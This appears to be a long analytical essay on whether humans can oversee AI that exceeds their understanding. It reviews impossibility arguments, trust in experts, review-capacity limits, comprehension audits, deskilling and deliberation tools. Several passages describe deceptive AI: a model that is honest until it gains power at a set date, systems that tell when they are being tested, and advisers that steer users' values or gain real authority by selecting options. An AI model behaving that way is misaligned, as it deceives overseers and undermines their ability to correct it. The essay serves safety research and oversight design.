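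*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, but CSER replies that developers could in principle build one that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate checks with a small error rate. Their impossibility theorem limits AI checkers as much as human ones, so it doesn't show that people are worse placed than AI to judge an AI system.

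*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that complete control is impossible. It imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI that must follow every order. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. So no system can follow every order, but no soldier can either, and armies still function. A system that rejected this one order as meaningless and shut down whenever people asked it to would be controllable enough for most purposes.

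He also sets a very high standard in his other arguments. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for 100% certainty. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and that they can make advanced AI safer, but writes that with risks to human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". That would mean it doesn't matter whether the risk is 50% or 0.1%. Most people would think it matters enormously, and an overseer choosing between two systems needs to know which risk is smaller, even if neither is zero.

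The philosopher Marcus Arvan doubts that tests can provide even this much. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. No test before that date could distinguish the two, and the same problem arises for any later date. He concludes that researchers can never know whether a model is aligned until it misbehaves.

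This shows that no finite set of observations can logically exclude every bad rule, but that is also true of observations of people, bridges and the sunrise. Engineers trust a bridge that has passed its tests because they know how steel behaves and have no reason to expect it to change suddenly. Arvan's remedy relies on policing and social incentives, as people do with each other, but the evidence that these work also comes from the past, so his argument applies to it too. His argument is much stronger for a system that can tell when people are testing it and has a reason to behave well until it gains power. The overseer with ten tests faced that possibility, and more of the same tests hardly helped her. She would need other evidence to judge how likely it is, such as how the training shaped the system or what its internal activity looks like.

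### When the worst case matters

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses computational complexity theory instead. Suppose a programmer builds a system that is safe if and only if a logical formula is true for every choice of its variables. A single input that makes the formula false proves the system unsafe. But there is no known way to give a short proof of safety for every safe system, just as there is no known way to give a short proof that a delivery route is the shortest. Checking every input to a formula with 300 variables would take $2^{300}$ attempts.

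The theorem covers only error rates below the smallest possible nonzero rate, though Yao says the result also holds if people tolerate a small rate of error. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, that smallest rate is $2^{-300}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. Yao's standard for high-stakes uses is far looser, at most one error in a billion. Someone could test a system on three billion random inputs and, if it passed them all, be about 95% confident that it met that standard for inputs of the same kind. This would take a lot of computing, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

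Random tests don't help against an opponent who looks for the one bad input, and Yao argues that a capable, misaligned AI would in effect be such an opponent. This is a good reason to care about the worst case, but not to think that every system people build will be that hard to check. For example, a programmer who wants an easily checked system would avoid building it around an arbitrary formula with 300 variables.

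Another of Yao's theorems holds that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system has zero probability of being safe. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold. In any case, developers don't choose systems at random. Yao leaves open the possibility of avoiding the problem by limiting what systems can do or by finding designs that are safe by construction.

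*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises a paper with lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment that hold even in best-case scenarios. The bounds concern how much information it takes to pick out the right goal from many possible ones. One commenter replied that training on 30 trillion pieces of text already provides about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some information is much easier to obtain than other information. These bounds are about how hard it is to teach a system the right goal, so they don't show whether people could recognise a system that had learned it.

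No one yet knows whether it is possible to build a highly capable system that is also easy to check. Developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, and the resulting models are nothing like a program with a few fixed loops. Even a system designed to be checked would need a formal statement of what it must never do. For a railway, engineers can require that no two trains are ever on the same stretch of track. Nobody has written a comparable definition of harm to people, and a proof checker could confirm only that the system meets the definition its developers supply.

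## Trust, comprehension and what is left for human deliberation

Railway passengers never see the proof that two trains can't be on the same stretch of track. They rely on the engineers who wrote it and the inspectors who approved it, and this usually works. If overseers had similarly good grounds for relying on an AI system, they could oversee it without evaluating everything it produced. Premise 3, that oversight requires evaluation, would then be false in the sense the argument needs.

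### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asks how people can rationally believe things they have no evidence for. He answers that a person has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to believe it. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis knows something about the cardiologist, such as who recommended him, but hardly anything about her own heart. Hardwig thinks she would be less rational if she insisted on diagnosing herself, because her diagnosis would be cruder than the cardiologist's. She can ask other doctors about him, but then she depends on them.

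Scientists depend on each other just as much. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

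Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects the idea that such trust involves no evidence. For an overseer, this dispute matters less than Hardwig's condition that the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In physics, it ends with people whose colleagues can test their arguments. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, but notes that this concern matters less among experts, who can detect bias and lies in each other. On a problem beyond human cognition, the chain might end with an AI system that has no human peers, so its honesty would matter much more.

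### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made trust in experts sound too blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

1. the arguments they give
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what third parties think of their competence, including their formal credentials
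4. their interests and biases
5. their past record

Goldman doubts that a novice can often judge an expert's argument directly. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Language models answer this way on almost any subject, whether or not they are right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An AI system's arguments are better evidence when a capable opponent has tried to refute them, as in debate.

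Agreement among experts is worth little if they don't think independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his opinion. Goldman calls them "merely his clones". Copies of an AI model are closer to literal clones, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about the mistakes they share. Agreement between models from different companies should count for more, but those models have learned from much of the same text.

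Credentials work for people because someone who passes a medical exam can usually do much that the exam didn't test. This is less true of AI systems, which can solve expert-level problems and then fail in unexpected ways. A developer can also change a system after it has passed, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Examiners also can't mark answers to a problem that no person can solve, unless the answers come with something like a formal proof.

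A novice can often find out who is paying an expert witness. She can also find out who owns an AI system, and has reason for caution if the owner wants to sell it. But the system may have acquired an objective in training that its owner doesn't know about. AI is easier to investigate than people in one respect. Researchers can look at a model's internal activity, or they can ask it to assess the same product a thousand times under different company names to see whether the name changes its verdict, a test that a human expert would soon recognize.

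The past record is probably the best of the five. An AI system can answer more test questions in an afternoon than a surgeon performs operations in a career. Some claims that a novice can't judge today, such as a forecast of next month's rainfall, will become easy to judge later. But a record covers only questions that somebody could eventually score. A system that gets 99% of those right may do much worse on questions that nobody can score, especially if it can tell the two kinds apart.

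### Why people can delegate to other people

Few bookkeepers with access to a company's accounts steal from it. Most would be ashamed to, and they know an auditor might notice and they could go to prison. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that the norms and institutions that make it "tolerably safe" to delegate to people don't constrain AI systems. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains part of the difference. Accountability works by making a person's future depend on what she decides now, and an AI system has no such stake.

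A court can still fine the company that built the system, which gives the company a reason to be careful. Some safeguards also work even if the system has no conscience or fear of prison. *Accountability Asymmetry* recommends limiting a system's authority and making its important actions reviewable and reversible. For example, a bank can hold a large transfer for a day so that somebody can cancel it. But some actions, such as publishing a secret, can't be reversed. Requiring two signatures is also much less useful if both come from copies of the same model.

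Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and vary with context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at judging what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. Only the last directly concerns problems beyond human cognition. Limited attention, for example, could make oversight fail even if every output were easy to judge.

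### Too hard to judge or too much to read

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 short programs, and an overseer needs ten minutes to check each one. She can understand all of them, but checking them will take about ten months of full-time work, and by then the system will have written many more. Extra reviewers would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help with a single proof that no person can follow.

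*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm oversight long before the output is beyond experts' understanding. In the open-source AI projects they studied, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the spring of 2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for code changes with no detectable use of AI, and to 36% for changes with detectable use.

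These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across nearly three times as much code. That doesn't prove the reviews got worse, since the code may have contained fewer mistakes or an AI tool may have caught them first. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, but fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit them in bulk, down from about half.

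Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the problem with a simple model. If $V$ is the number of items to review in a period, $L$ the time each one needs and $C$ the reviewers' total time, they can review everything properly only while

$$V \times L \le C.$$

If the work grows by a fraction $g$ each year and the reviewers start with $s$ times as much time as they need, they fall behind after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

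years, assuming that nobody hires more of them. At 30% growth, an office with twice the time it needs falls behind after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff buys it only another 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original 2.6 years to about five. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. A patent office, for example, could charge each application against a limit according to its length and number of claims, so that nobody would have to judge its content before deciding whether to admit it.

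Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. One month's surge isn't a trend. Still, the office can't easily control how many applications it receives, because anyone can file one. An AI company, by contrast, controls how many agents it runs, so it could limit their output to what its staff can review, though it might then fall behind competitors that didn't.

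AI reviewers could also raise $C$ as fast as AI authors raise $V$. As Naito points out, somebody must then verify the reviewers, but testing them with planted errors could take much less work than reading everything. The remaining danger is that AI reviewers and authors share blind spots that the planted errors don't test.

People also don't need to check everything immediately. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, argue that an unchecked idea does no harm until someone builds on it. It then becomes a debt, and a mistake in it does more harm with each further result that depends on it. They suggest recording which claims depend on which others and who has checked them, and allowing no important decision until someone has checked the claims behind it or an accountable person has explicitly accepted the risk. Mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's Navier–Stokes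 manuscript when the company released its 722 papers. They can leave most of those papers unread for now, as long as they know which ones they are relying on.

### Auditing what people understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and his co-authors proposed audits that would test the people responsible for AI research instead of testing its output. The auditors would preferably come from outside the company, with access to its code and plans. They would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. Then they would call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody had time to prepare.

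The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble the oral exam for a doctorate. The team could use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to answer questions. At least one member would have to understand thoroughly how the design works, how the code behaves and why the team made its main choices. Somebody would also need to be familiar with the results and how the team analysed them. Nobody would have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since the field can't yet do so.

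The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work until the team had closed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated fails, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The company could appeal. Individuals would not be punished, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know.

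A few audits could reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of a company's projects would fail and auditors chose 17 at random, the chance that at least one of the 17 failed would be

$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99.$$

If only 5% would fail, they would need 90 audits for the same confidence. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but would probably miss a single sabotaged component.

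Nobody has tried such an audit at a leading AI company. Outside auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or can end their access, and competition could tempt companies to weaken the standard. A deeper limitation is that an audit can only confirm understanding that people already have. A team that had produced the Riemann proof would fail if it had to explain every step, even though a proof checker had verified them all. In a field without a checker, the company would have to give up work that its staff couldn't understand, or wait until they did. The audits also don't require people to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is what an overseer most needs to know to decide whether it is safe.

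### Losing the skill to supervise

Human understanding may decline as AI does more of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual goes wrong. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, so the better the automation, the less prepared they are for the unusual cases they still have to handle.

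A randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gives some evidence of this. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the other group. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The experiment measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. It still matters for oversight, because today's beginners are supposed to become the experts who supervise later systems.

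Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence from people who supervise AI agents. Many agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues fear that AI developers will train new models on these careless approvals.

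Much of this evidence comes from short studies and people's own reports. Celik and Al-Hashimi mention a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but they add that this doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. People may simply think less about easy tasks. Airlines face the same problem with autopilots and have pilots practise emergencies in simulators. AI companies could likewise have researchers do some work unaided and rotate the people who review agents, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, though this would use up some of the time AI saves.

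### Delegating facts and delegating wishes

Hardwig's argument covers only claims for which there is evidence. A doctor may know that a treatment extends patients' lives by eight months on average and causes constant nausea. His patient decides whether eight more months are worth the nausea, and his training gives him no authority over that decision. If an AI system could predict her survival more accurately, she should use its prediction, but she would still have to decide what she wanted.

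Whoever supplies the facts can influence the decision. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that selects the options managers see and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, even if the managers still sign every decision. Similarly, a patient can't choose a milder treatment that her adviser never mentions. She can partly protect herself by asking a second adviser for options before she sees the first one's list.

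People can also be wrong, by their own standards, about what to want. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes "moral blind spots" among the ways human raters bring systematic error into training. In the past, most people in many societies accepted slavery, and an AI system that had accurately learned their values would have learned to accept it too.

### Instructions for a superintelligence

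In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI would do what people wanted, and asks whether people could tell it anything sensible. He expects the AI to have options that people couldn't have imagined and that don't fit their concepts. No person can give an example of such an option, so he uses the analogy of humans serving ants.

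In one of Conitzer's stories, ants want anteaters dead, and people get satisfaction from killing anteaters. So the people breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to the ant colonies and spear them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. Safer instructions limit how much people can help. People who may only give the ants information can't explain why a fungus is killing their colonies. People who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away, but can't develop a drug against the fungus. In the last story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. Its members disagree, and Conitzer suspects that the question may have no answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

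Each story resembles a real proposal, such as building an AI that only answers questions. MONA, the training method that rewards only steps an overseer expects to work, is much like the rule that people may take only actions ants would recognise, and has a similar drawback.

How much this matters depends on whether AI will be to people as people are to ants. Conitzer acknowledges that if AI only slightly surpasses the best human experts, people could still contribute usefully to decisions with enough effort. He doubts it would stop there, and cites quantum physics, which people use without grasping it intuitively, as a sign that they are already near some limit of comprehension. But people, unlike ants, can ask questions, and an AI system could describe an option by its effects on things people already care about, such as who would live and what they would be free to do. That would be enough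 for many decisions, though not if people also needed new concepts to understand the most important effects.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every other problem in philosophy. One of these is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover what is right as it might discover a law of physics, and some questions about what to want would become questions of fact. Conitzer still has some hope, because programmers often find good enough solutions to problems they can't solve perfectly.

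Wei Dai, who doubted that small pieces of reasoning add up to good judgement, raised a different worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and he sees no reason to assume that human values are more robust. Someone who has always treated her neighbours fairly may behave terribly if she suddenly gains power over millions of people. An AI system trying to help people could create such situations by giving them new powers and choices faster than they could adjust. Another system could deliberately search for arguments that change people's values. Dai's worry applies even when people fully understand the choice they face, unlike the ants in Conitzer's stories.

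This is a serious problem for human oversight, because the overseer uses her own values to judge the result. It is also hard to test. If people come to accept something that shocked their grandparents, their values may have worsened or improved, and someone who measures only how much those values changed can't tell which.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help people work out together what they want. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions.

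Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then wrote several statements that the group might agree on, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

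The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The system's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The result is still useful because the system did at least as well as these mediators and can work with very many groups at once.

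The researchers measured whether people agreed and whether they liked the statements, but neither measure shows that a group reached a wise decision. The system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on a statement that relied on a false claim. Everybody could also understand the questions. A group that had to choose between options it couldn't understand might still agree on a well-written statement.

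People's views may converge because they have learned from each other or because the mediator's wording has steered them. The risk of steering is greater when developers train an adviser on its users' satisfaction. A music service can please a listener by finding the jazz she already likes, or by playing her so much chart music that she comes to like it. She may be equally satisfied either way, and chart music may be cheaper to supply. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs or values became less aligned with reality, although they rated the conversations favourably. Users' ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against steering. People could record what they want before they hear any advice. If that later changes, they could ask advisers with different wording and different owners whether there are good reasons for the change.

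### Time to think

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity take much longer over such questions, in a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level. It would then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what future it wanted before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Conitzer also mentions a long reflection as a way to find reasonably good answers, if people can avoid a race to superintelligence.

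The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea in 2021. He said the world would need a government strong enough to forbid major change everywhere to stop any group from going ahead on its own, and such a government might never give up that power. Supporters can answer that only irreversible steps would have to wait, while ordinary life and small experiments continued, but somebody would still have to decide which steps were irreversible and enforce the decision. Dai's worry also applies to the reflection itself, since people's values could go wrong during it.

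Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Evaluators could test the model during that time. Amodei also wants outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His objection is a reason to examine who writes the rules and whom they cover, but it doesn't show that the wait would fail to make AI safer.

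Another objection is that 60 to 90 days is very little time. By METR's figures, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 110 days, so the frontier could advance by more than half a doubling during the wait if other companies didn't wait too. But the wait would apply to each much stronger model, so it could slow the growth itself, which in Naito's model helps far more than a single delay. If such models would otherwise arrive every 180 days and the wait added a full 90 days each time, progress would slow by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working in the meantime.

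Waiting also doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the model better at the end. Bodkin and colleagues note that no existing proposal to pace AI development requires evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest that auditors could carry out 17 audits in a quarter, which is about as long as the 90-day wait. A regulator could therefore let a company use its new model after the wait only if its staff had passed the audits.
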